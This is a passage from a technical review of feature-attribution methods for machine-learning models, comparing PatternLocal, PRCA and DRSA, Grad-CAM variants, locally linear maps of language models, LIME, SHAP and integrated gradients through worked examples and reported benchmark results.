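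In the linear task, each image contains one of the shapes in a fixed position. In another, the shape has a random position and rotation. In a third, called XOR, both shapes are present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match in this respect. Every task has one version with independent noise in each pixel and another with smoothed noise. Smoothing turns background pixels next to a shape into suppressors, because they then share noise with pixels inside the shape.

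Clark and colleagues evaluated explanations with two main measures. The first, the earth mover's distance, measures how much importance must move, and how far, to get from where a method puts it to where it belongs. The second is the share of the importance that falls on the correct pixels. They tested 16 attribution methods on three types of classifier and compared them with alternatives that ignore the classifier, such as Laplace and Sobel filters, which highlight edges.

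Smoothed noise made the explanations worse in most cases. With this noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR task and the moving-shapes task. Clark and colleagues caution that the moving shapes had to stand out strongly for the classifiers to learn them, which also makes them easy for an edge filter to detect. PatternNet, an earlier extension of patterns to neural networks, did well in the linear task but less well in most of the others.

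#### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, moving-shape and XOR tasks, using classifiers with at least 90% accuracy. It did much better than the other methods in the XOR task and in the moving-shape task with independent noise. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was level with or worse than the edge filters. In a further XOR test on smaller images, PatternLocal stayed stable as they gradually raised the proportion of smoothed noise, while the other methods got worse. They also tried simplified inputs, and LIME improved markedly on a low-rank version of the images.

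The tuning makes these results optimistic. For each dataset and classifier, the search tried 200 settings and kept the one whose explanations came closest to the correct pixels on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none. The allowed kernel widths ran from 0.5 to 30, so the search could choose a wide kernel wherever that removed suppressors. Someone explaining a real classifier does not know the correct pixels, so they could not tune the width this way.

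The second benchmark contains 7,500 images of 128 by 128 pixels, made by adding three to five artificial lesions to real brain scans. A third of the images are for testing. The classifier labels the lesions' shapes as regular or irregular. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. The table gives average errors (lower is better), first for complete explanations and then for only the parts with an importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

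| Method | Distance error, complete | Share outside lesions, complete | Distance error, above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

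On complete explanations, PatternLocal did worse than every method tested except LIME. When only importance above the threshold was counted, it had the lowest distance error, but 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions. Integrated gradients had a smaller share outside, although that share varied widely from image to image. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that using the threshold is more realistic because people look only at the most important regions. Their argument is reasonable, but their conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" across both benchmarks is too strong.

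#### Suppression or salience?

Suppressors may not be the main reason explanations of images go wrong. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in the third none did. They measured how much importance five attribution methods assigned to the watermark's area in test images with and without the watermark.

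The first group of networks had clearly learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs. Yet the explanations highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen it in training. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while how the watermark was related to the class in training explained at most 3%. If suppression were the main cause, networks trained with watermarks equally common in both classes should have differed noticeably from those trained without any.

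This result weakens the case for attributing every highlighted background in an image explanation to suppressors. It may not apply to TRIP's tables of standardised features, which have no edges or bright areas. However, unusually large values can inflate contributions there too.

#### Removing the correlations beforehand

Another remedy is whitening, which transforms the features before training so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five whitening or related transformations on small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise. With the three best, the explanations were on average almost as good as those for images with independent noise, but the gains varied between attribution methods and types of classifier.

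The two-sensor example helps to explain why whitening only partly works. The most direct method replaces x by Σₓ^(−1/2)x, which turns the weights w into Σₓ^(1/2)w, halfway between the coefficients and the pattern Σₓw. The weights (1, −1) become (0.89, −0.45), so the second weight is still half as large in magnitude as the first. It is no longer a mistake, because the transformed second feature contains some of x₁ and therefore some of the signal, but it no longer describes the original second sensor.

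Whitening would also stop TRIP's reconstruction penalty from affecting the choice of axes. When the variance is 1 in every direction, any k orthonormal axes leave a variance of d − k unreconstructed, so the penalty is the same for all of them.

### A question about the classifier or about the data

The coefficient of −1 on the second sensor is correct. If someone raised the recorded value of x₂ by one and left x₁ alone, the classifier's score would fall by one. The pattern's zero would give the wrong prediction for this change. But if the heartbeat itself became stronger, both sensors would rise together and the score would stay the same.

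*True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrates both needs by comparing interventional Shapley values, which ignore the links between features, with observational ones, which account for them. In one test, using data from an online lender, hypothetical applicants changed their features to the average one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This test almost guarantees that result, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value equals the change in the model's output when that feature is moved to its average. In the other test, a simulated response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of them.

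However, observational Shapley values still give credit to suppressors. In the two-sensor example, suppose s = −1 and d = 1, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The expected score is 0 given either reading alone and −1 given both, so each sensor gets −0.5, half the credit. The second sensor is informative only in combination with the first, and Shapley values count that combined information.

In their 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions can serve purposes such as checking a model or making discoveries only if every feature with non-zero importance is statistically associated with the class. Applied to one feature at a time, this condition also rules out features that matter only through interactions, a problem that *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes with looking at variables separately. In PatternLocal's test case, the class is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₁ alone is as useless for predicting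 it as x₃. No single pixel helps predict the class in the XOR task either, although the benchmark counts the shapes' pixels as correct. Near a sample with positive s₂, however, a higher x₁ makes a positive class more likely, while x₃ still makes no difference. A local version of the condition can therefore distinguish x₁ from x₃, which the global version cannot.

For a single TRIP decision, one can report both the coefficients, Cg, and the pattern, ΣₓCg. A feature with a large coefficient and a pattern entry near zero is probably cancelling noise. A feature with a small coefficient and a large pattern entry varies with the score but has little direct effect on it. The distinction matters most for protected attributes. If a hiring model gives sex a large coefficient, it may be favouring one sex or removing an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another feature. A pattern entry near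 zero would support the second explanation but not prove it, because covariance detects only linear relationships and does not show what causes them.

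## Subspaces in the hidden layers of trained networks

TRIP suits features that mean the same thing in every sample, such as the alcohol content of a wine. What a pixel represents changes from picture to picture. A weighted sum of pixels compares a picture with one fixed template, so if a dog moves twenty pixels to the left, its fur falls on different weights. Covering every position, size and pose would take a great many axes. The problem is even clearer with word counts, which discard word order. "The film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good" have the same counts, so every projection gives them the same coordinates, and no network applied afterwards can tell them apart.

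Networks for pictures and text deal with position and word order in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output. One can therefore leave a trained network as it is and look for axes among the activations, the outputs of the units in one hidden layer. If φ(x) stands for these activations, the coordinates are z = Cᵀφ(x). By the chain rule, local slopes g in the subspace correspond to the feature coefficients

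w = J(x)ᵀCg

where J(x) is the Jacobian of φ, here with one row per activation and one column per feature. The product J(x)ᵀC takes the place of the loadings, but it changes with the input. Suppose two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and an axis gives each a weight of 0.71. The coordinate is then 0.71 · |x₁ − x₂|. The first feature has an effective loading of 0.71 when it is the larger of the two and −0.71 when it is the smaller, so no fixed table of loadings exists.

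### Directions that matter to the output

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, choose axes for a hidden layer by their relevance to one class score. They call the method principal relevant component analysis, or PRCA. It needs an attribution method that gives each activation aⱼ a share Rⱼ of the score, and they mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of one layer after another, from the output back to the input. Dividing each share by its activation gives

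cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ

with cⱼ = 0 for inactive units. This vector c acts as a set of slopes. If the shares are gradient times activation, c is simply the gradient.

For a matrix U of d orthonormal axes, the relevance of the subspace is

R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

which multiplies coordinates by slopes, just as gᵀz does in TRIP. If several such subspaces at right angles together fill the layer, their relevances add up to aᵀc, the total for the layer.

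PRCA then takes the following steps.

1. Run many pictures of one class through the network, and record a and c for each.
2. Average acᵀ + caᵀ over them, and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the axes. They maximise the average relevance.
3. For the picture to explain, compute the relevance of the subspace and that of the remainder.
4. Carry each of the two amounts back to the pixels with the same attribution method. This gives two heatmaps, which under mild conditions add up to the ordinary one.

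In step 2, PCA without centring would use the average of aaᵀ, and the average gradient outer product would use only the gradients. PRCA combines activations and gradients, so it favours directions that are both active and important to the score.

The relevance of one subspace can exceed the total. Suppose a layer has two units, with a = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), so that only the first unit affects the score and the total relevance is 3. For this single sample, the leading PRCA direction is (0.89, 0.45), with a relevance of 4, and the direction at right angles to it has a relevance of −1. The leading direction therefore gives weight to the second unit, even though that unit has no effect on the score. Averaging over samples removes this weight only if a₂c₁ averages to zero, which is unlikely after a ReLU because its outputs are never negative. Chormai and colleagues say PRCA can ignore strong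 activity to which the model is invariant, but this example shows that it may do so only in part.

#### How much one direction keeps

"Explaining a Nonlinear Classifier's Decisions by Local Contributions in a Learned Linear Subspace" tests PRCA on photographs from two large public collections, ImageNet (50 classes) and Places365 (seven classes). The networks are convolutional, so a layer applies the same filters at every location of a picture. Each location has its own activation vector, and one set of axes serves them all. For each class, the paper uses 10,000 vectors, taken from 20 random locations in each of 500 training pictures.

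They judged each heatmap by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the picture, most relevant first, and filling the holes from the surroundings. The faster the class score falls, the better the heatmap has located what the network uses. The table gives the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better, for heatmaps that keep the whole layer or only one direction. VGG16, NFNet-F0 and ResNet18 are standard image classifiers, and A and B are two separately trained copies of VGG16.

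| Network and attribution method | Whole layer | Random direction | First PCA direction | First PRCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 A, LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.92 | 5.36 |
| VGG16 B, LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 6.64 | 3.84 |
| VGG16 A, Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 6.07 | 5.75 |
| VGG16 B, Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 5.85 | 5.56 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.89 | 3.80 |

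PRCA had the best single direction in every row, but its lead over PCA was small in the last three. For ResNet18, the lead was well within the error bars of up to 0.42. In the first two rows, one direction did better than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to inhibitory signals that the first direction leaves out, like the −1 in the example above.

A good heatmap does not mean that the network could classify pictures from one direction alone. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) tests more directly whether a subspace is enough for classification, by projecting the activations onto subspaces of increasing size and measuring accuracy. It found that the leading directions of the original PRCA tend to favour classes that the network separates by a large margin. With a modified objective that cannot become negative,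 about 100 dimensions were enough to match the network's original accuracy.

### Splitting a score among several subspaces

One heatmap can mix several reasons for a decision. For the class "basketball", the network responds to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Chormai and colleagues' second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into K subspaces and tries to give each reason its own. Let R⁺ₖₙ be the relevance of subspace k for sample n, with negative values set to zero. DRSA maximises

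((1/K) Σₖ √mₖ)², where mₖ = √((1/N) Σₙ (R⁺ₖₙ)²)

The value of mₖ is higher when a subspace is very relevant to a few samples than when the same total relevance is spread evenly. For example, relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.8, while 2 and 2 give 2. The outer formula instead favors balance between subspaces, since mₖ values of 4 and 4 give 4, but 8 and 0 give 2. The objective has no closed-form solution. DRSA starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between taking gradient steps and replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2), the nearest orthonormal matrix, which TRIP also computes during training. Different starts may therefore lead to different subspaces.

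With four subspaces, Chormai and colleagues removed patches according to all four heatmaps in parallel. On VGG16 A with LRP, the score fell from 5.97 for the ordinary heatmap to 2.81 for DRSA. Four random subspaces scored 4.07, so splitting the layer, even at random, accounts for 60% of the improvement. A version of DRSA that uses only the activations, with a in place of c, scored 3.20. Including the model's response therefore lowered the score by a further 0.39, about twice the largest error bar. DRSA had the lowest or equal lowest score in all six settings. Heatmaps that highlight separate places score better, so this is a weak test of whether a method separates reasons that share the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a wing.

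#### Watermarks, butterflies and forged heatmaps

VGG16 A is known to rely on watermarks of Chinese characters when it recognises cartons. One of the four DRSA subspaces for this class visibly responded to the watermark, and its relevance distinguished pictures with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909. An older method that clusters whole heatmaps reached 0.842.

Chormai and colleagues then subtracted the subspace's relevance from the carton score. They subtracted only the excess over the class average because the separation was incomplete and the subspace still contained other evidence, especially negative evidence. On a test set of cartons and four similar classes, adding watermarks to a quarter of the pictures without cartons lowered the network's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last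 layer on watermarked pictures. DRSA doesn't require anyone to make such pictures, but someone must look at a few heatmaps and recognise the problem.

Another demonstration split a layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces for six kinds of butterfly. A subspace matched a species if the upper quartile of its relevance for that species exceeded the 85th percentile for all the butterflies. This rule produced ten matches. One subspace responded to white dots, which both monarchs and admirals have, and another to the orange and black texture of the monarch alone. Unlike the matches, these descriptions come from people looking at heatmaps.

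The third case concerns pictures altered imperceptibly so that the heatmap shows an unrelated target while the prediction stays the same. For 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers, the part of the altered heatmap from the first PRCA direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the target. Including more directions made the result resemble the target. Chormai and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it covers one class at one layer of one network.

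They also acknowledge that PRCA and DRSA need access to the chosen layer, or to all layers when used with LRP. Shapley values do not have the form the relevance formula requires, so they must be approximated. Both methods also inherit the difficulties of the underlying attribution method, including the work of adapting it to each new kind of network.

### The gradient through a PCA layer

Some image classifiers have a built-in PCA step. They reduce the activations q of a late layer to a few principal components and pass these to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that works well with little data. *PCA- and SVM-Grad-CAM for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Omae, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, to these classifiers. Grad-CAM takes the small map that each filter produces in the last convolutional layer, weights it by the summed gradient of the class score with respect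 to its entries, adds the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero.

The PCA layer computes p = Vᵀ(q − u), where u is the average activation vector and the columns of V are the axes. Omae works out its gradient in closed form. With ReLU units and two ordinary layers between the maps and the PCA step, it is

∂p/∂x = Vᵀ D₂W₂D₁W₁

where x now stands for the entries of the last convolutional maps, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This is the transpose of J(x)ᵀC written out, and like OpenBox it is exact as long as no unit switches. Each row leads to a separate pair of heatmaps, one for regions that raise the component and one for regions that lower it.

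A component's heatmap shows what changes that component, which may have little to do with the class, because PCA chooses its axes by variance. To explain the decision, one has to multiply each heatmap by the slope of the SVM's score along that component, as Omae's second method does. These slopes, the counterpart of g, are constant for a linear SVM but vary from picture to picture for the common nonlinear kind. The closed form makes the structure easy to see, but automatic differentiation would give the same numbers, since a PCA layer is linear.

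### Linear maps inside language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which has 3,072 entries in the model Llama 3.2 3B. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows how to write the whole computation for one given text as

y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i, Jᵢ is a matrix, and y is the output vector from which the model reads off its prediction.

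Each nonlinear step in these models multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. Golden computes those factors once and then treats them as constants. One such step is x · s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so holding it fixed gives the exact output, 0.88 · 2 = 1.76, while multiplying x by the true slope of 1.09 would give 2.18. But if x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true slope predicts, and the fixed factor predicts a rise of only 0.088. Golden's matrices therefore reproduce the output for the given text but do not describe how a small change in the input would affect it.

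The same treatment fixes the divisor in each normalisation step and the weights in each attention step, where the model mixes information from different tokens. Golden applied it to several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The error was about one part in a million at ordinary precision and one in a thousand at half precision. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used double precision and reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the model's output.

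The products Jᵢxᵢ are the tokens' contributions, measured from zero, and they sum exactly to the output. However, they omit each token's influence on the factors held fixed. For example, if the word "not" matters mainly by changing which other words the model attends to, its product does not include that effect.

#### How few directions?

Golden measures the dimension of each matrix by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the squares of all the other singular values add up to 1% of the largest square. Golden concludes that a few directions are enough to approximate the whole computation.

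The two measurements are not enough to support that conclusion. For any single input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, regardless of how the model computes y. Stable rank also doesn't account for the direction of the input, which may be nearly orthogonal to the strongest direction. A direct test would be to remove the weak directions and check whether the prediction stays the same.

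The content of the matrices is better evidence that they reflect the model's computation. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and to the predicted word, "only". Golden also took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from an intermediate layer and mixed their effect into other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". These are pilot results with a few examples. The matrices are valid only for the exact text they were computed from, and computing them for eight tokens took 10 to 20 seconds.

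#### One map for all texts

Averaging Jacobians over many texts gives a fixed matrix. In tests on two older language models, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by such a matrix captures relations between word forms almost as well as a linear map with an added constant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages over 1,000 texts and over positions within them. The resulting matrix for a hidden layer, called the Jacobian lens, maps changes in that layer to changes in the final one. It gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed direction in the hidden layer, and shifting the layer's activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point.

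In Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, combinations of up to about 25 of these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but they had a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation of that item for another. The part of their concept vectors within these directions held 6 to 7% of the variance, and swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector at equal strength did so in 5%. As with PRCA, choosing directions by variance would have missed much of what affected the output.

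An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in four open language models by comparing singular values. It shows that the strength of a direction in the average is the product of the size of its effect, its steadiness over later token positions, and its consistency across texts. As with averaged gradients, opposite effects in different texts cancel out. The paper also proves that this strength does not determine the direction's share of the variance, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding.

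*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds small subspaces near the output, but with a different construction. It divides each hidden state into four mutually orthogonal parts, removing them one at a time, starting with the part closest to the prediction. The second and third parts occupied less than 1% of the dimensions, although the method did not force them to be that small.

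### What a hidden projection gives up

Moving the axes to a hidden layer makes it harder to know which changes to the input leave the output unchanged, because one can no longer list in advance the directions that never matter. In TRIP, if two inputs have the same coordinates, so does every input on the straight line between them. This fails in the earlier example with |x₁ − x₂|, where the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have the coordinate 1.41 but their midpoint, (2, 2), has the coordinate 0.

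PRCA and DRSA also leave the rest of the layer connected to the output. The network can therefore assign different classes to two pictures with the same coordinates, and a plot of those coordinates cannot show exact contours of the output. In the networks that Omae studies, by contrast, the SVM receives only the principal components. With two components, one could draw the decision regions exactly, but the plot would not show which pixels determined a point's position.

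Mapping a hidden subspace back to the input also requires choosing a method, and LRP, Shapley values and gradients can produce different heatmaps, whereas in TRIP the mapped-back coefficients follow from g by one multiplication. The heatmaps have to be read one picture at a time because a pixel that shows a wing in one photograph may show a leaf in the next, but a coefficient for alcohol refers to the same measurement in every wine.

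## Comparison with other local attribution methods

Heatmaps are hard to compare because nobody knows the right answer for a photograph. With a small formula, one can work out every method's answer by hand. The worked example with two axes, written in terms of its three features, is

f(x) = (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + 0.5x₃ − 1.5

The sample is (1, 0.5, 2) and the reference is zero for every feature. The output rises by 2, from −1.5 at the reference to 0.5 at the sample.

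| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Subspace fit, σ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 2.48 |

The subspace fit agrees with gradient times input when its kernel is narrow. The row for σ = 1 is calculated for normally distributed coordinates, as in the earlier table of kernel widths.

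Along the path that integrated gradients uses, the slope of the squared term grows steadily from zero. Its average is half the final slope, so features 1 and 2 get half as much as under gradient times input. Shapley values can be calculated by expanding the square, which at the sample gives 0.36 for the x₁² term, 0.16 for the x₂² term and 0.48 for the joint term. Adding feature 1 raises the output by 0.36 if feature 2 is still at zero and by 0.84 if feature 2 has already been added, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on any polynomial of degree two or less. They differ on x₁²x₂, where integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the total and the Shapley value gives it half.

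Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its reference value and records the drop in output. It counts the joint term once for each feature, so the sum of these drops is too large.

Gradient times input ranks feature 1 highest, while integrated gradients and Shapley values rank feature 3 highest. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient times input measures the effect of a small proportional change. If every feature grew by 1%, the output would rise by about 0.03, and feature 1 would contribute 0.012 of that, more than either of the others. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the output's whole rise from −1.5 to 0.5, and feature 3 accounts for half of it.

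In this example, the attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depend on how the network computes the function. If one unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and the next unit squares it, the basic rule splits the squared term's value of 1 in proportion to 0.6 · 1 and 0.8 · 0.5. This gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as integrated gradients. For a ReLU network that reproduces the same function almost exactly, the basic rule gives about 1.2 and 0.8, because with ReLU units it amounts to gradient times input. These attributions sum to about 2 instead of 1, and the units' bias terms absorb the difference.

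### What each method needs

The methods also differ in practical ways. Most of the model-run counts below are the settings that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used for tabular data.

| Method | What it approximates | Neighbours | Completeness | Work per explanation | New model needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the sample | Points infinitely close | No | One backward pass | No |
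| SmoothGrad | Average slope nearby | Random noise around the sample | No | 100 backward passes | No |
| LIME | Output for altered copies | Made-up samples | No | 100 to 5,000 runs | No |
| SHAP | Average effect of learning a feature's value | Mixtures of the sample and training samples | Yes | Up to 50,000 runs | No |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the way from the reference | Points on a straight line | Yes | 20 backward passes | No |
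| LRP | Each unit's share of the score | None | Yes, apart from constants | One backward pass | No |
| Subspace fit | The network h near the coordinates | Training samples | No | One small regression | Yes |

The figure for SHAP comes from 500 feature subsets with 100 background samples each. The subspace fit needs no new runs because it can reuse the network's stored outputs for the training samples.

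TRIP's main drawback is that it only works on classifiers that start with a projection. A bank that already uses another kind of model can't explain it with TRIP. The bank could train a TRIP model to imitate the old one, but the coefficients would describe the imitation, and the bank would have to check how closely the two models agree near each applicant.

### One local fit with different neighbours

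Several of these methods have more in common than their names suggest. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that LIME, KernelSHAP (the usual way of estimating SHAP values), SmoothGrad and the gradient all choose coefficients v that minimise

E[π(u)(f(x′) − vᵀu)²] + λR(v)

Here x′ is a random neighbour of the sample, u is the linear model's input vector for x′, π is the weight of x′, and R is an optional penalty on large coefficients.

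In LIME for images, each entry of u is either one, which keeps a feature, or zero, which replaces it with its reference value. A neighbour's weight falls as more of its features are replaced. KernelSHAP uses the same neighbours but no penalty, and gives the most weight to those that keep nearly all the features or hardly any. SmoothGrad gives equal weight to the normally distributed neighbours described earlier, and approaches the gradient as their distribution narrows.

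The worked example shows how much the neighbours matter. Suppose a neighbour with q replaced features gets the weight exp(−q/σ²). As Tan and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and weighting all the neighbours equally. Without a penalty but with a constant term in the fit, LIME's coefficients for f then work out as 0.36 + 0.48p, 0.16 + 0.48p and 1. For a very wide kernel, p is one half and LIME returns the Shapley values. For a very narrow one, p is nearly 1 and LIME returns the occlusion scores. No width produces gradient times input, because every neighbour has at least one feature all the way at its reference, or else is the sample itself. SmoothGrad gives the exact slopes (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) for this function whatever the amount of noise, since the errors on the two sides of the sample cancel.

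#### Why LIME's answers vary from run to run

Tan and colleagues use the same formula to explain LIME's instability. With 20 features and the default width for images, σ = 0.25, a neighbour that loses half the features has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that loses a single feature has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 of the neighbours LIME draws lose at most one feature, so nearly all of its sample has almost no effect on the fit. The penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

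They measured the effect on 100 photographs by running LIME with ten random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-ranked image regions. Even with more than 2,000 neighbours, the overlap score was about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 regions. Drawing the neighbours directly with probability p gave stable lists with 200 to 400 neighbours. The two procedures approach the same answer as the number of neighbours grows.

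TRIP's fit also uses weights that become tiny at small kernel widths, but it has no penalty, so a factor common to all the weights cancels in the closed-form solution and doesn't change the slopes. A narrow kernel is a problem in TRIP only because it leaves too few neighbours.

#### Where the subspace fit belongs

In the general formula, TRIP's neighbours x′ are the training samples, u is the list of coordinates Cᵀx′, the weight depends on the distance between coordinates, and R is absent. Two variants that Tan and colleagues discuss, DLIME and ALIME, are similar to TRIP. DLIME also fits its linear model to training samples, which it takes from the cluster containing the nearest neighbour of the sample being explained, and it also gives the same answer every time. But it weights the whole cluster equally, and Tan and colleagues warn that the result may not be a good local approximation. ALIME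 generates its neighbours by adding noise, and weights them by their distance from the sample after an autoencoder has processed both.

ALIME's autoencoder learns to reconstruct inputs without any information about the classifier, so its learned distance may place two samples close together even when the classifier treats them very differently. TRIP avoids this problem because it measures distance in the coordinates that determine the output. A training sample can therefore be a good neighbour even if it is far away in the full feature space.

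#### Two families of answers

Han and colleagues extend the unified view to eight methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. For the last two, they match slopes instead of outputs. Integrated gradients corresponds to neighbours that are scaled-down copies of the sample, ξx, with ξ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient times input corresponds to values of ξ just below 1.

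The eight methods fall into two families. Those that add noise to the sample return slopes, while those that scale features or switch them off return slopes multiplied by feature values. Han and colleagues checked this on a linear model of life expectancy with 20 features. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, and the other methods recovered the weights times the inputs. Some apparent disagreement between methods therefore arises only because some report coefficients and others report contributions, and multiplying the coefficients by the feature values removes it.

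A method that only switches a feature on and off can miss the feature's local effect. For example, sin(wx) is zero both at the reference and at a sample where wx = π, so such a method gives the feature no importance, although the slope at the sample is −w. TRIP's fit would detect this slope if it had enough neighbours within a fraction of a wavelength.

Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network by changing the features each one ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the output. The on-off and scaling methods did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when a little noise was added instead. Which method does best on a benchmark can therefore depend on the test it uses. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners who faced conflicting explanations relied on personal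 preference. They instead advise deciding which changes the explanation should predict and choosing the matching neighbourhood.

### LIME on low-rank inputs

TRIP's fit differs from LIME's in its neighbours, weights and inputs, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of the subspace. A better test would change only LIME's inputs. The closest experiment is in the supplement to the PatternLocal paper, where Gjølbye and colleagues ran LIME on XAI-TRIS images described in three ways: by their 4,096 pixels, by superpixels (here, the blocks of a regular grid), and by a low-rank approximation, which replaces the pixels with a smaller set of weighted sums.

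LIME's explanations came much closer to the correct pixels with the low-rank inputs but got worse with the superpixels. Both reduce the number of coefficients to estimate, so that reduction can't fully account for the improvement, and the choice of directions must also matter. When a grid block covers part of a shape and part of the background, LIME can only assign both the same importance.

This is only mildly encouraging for the subspace fit. The classifier in these experiments was an ordinary network that used all the pixels, so its output could depend on parts of the image that the low-rank description omits. TRIP has no such omitted parts. Gjølbye and colleagues do not explain how they built the low-rank inputs, and they show the results as curves and example pictures without a table. They also tuned LIME's kernel width to bring the explanations close to the known pixels. Their score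 measures agreement with the shapes in the image, so a smoother explanation could score higher without describing the classifier any better.

PatternLocal worked with all the ways of describing the images, except that low-rank inputs made it worse when the images had moving shapes and smoothed noise. This is expected, because fixed weighted sums of pixels represent movement poorly.

### What an attribution can't reveal

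Completeness can conflict with a common use of attributions, which is deciding how to change an input. Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x(3 − x), at x = 2 with a reference of zero. The output rises from 0 to 2, so any complete method must give the feature +2. The slope at x = 2 is −1, so raising the feature lowers the score, but an applicant who saw the +2 might conclude that a higher value would help.

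Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and also linear, in the sense that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. In the theorem, a user sees the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the sample, such as rising or falling with income. If the model class is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of reasonably large ReLU networks is, the user does no better than guessing in the worst case. The probability of a correct answer when the model rises and the probability when it falls add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

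The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the sample fixed and changes it elsewhere. A complete attribution depends on outputs at or around the reference, so changing the function somewhere between the sample and the reference distribution can give the feature any attribution. A model whose output increases with the feature near the sample can therefore receive the same attribution as one whose output decreases.

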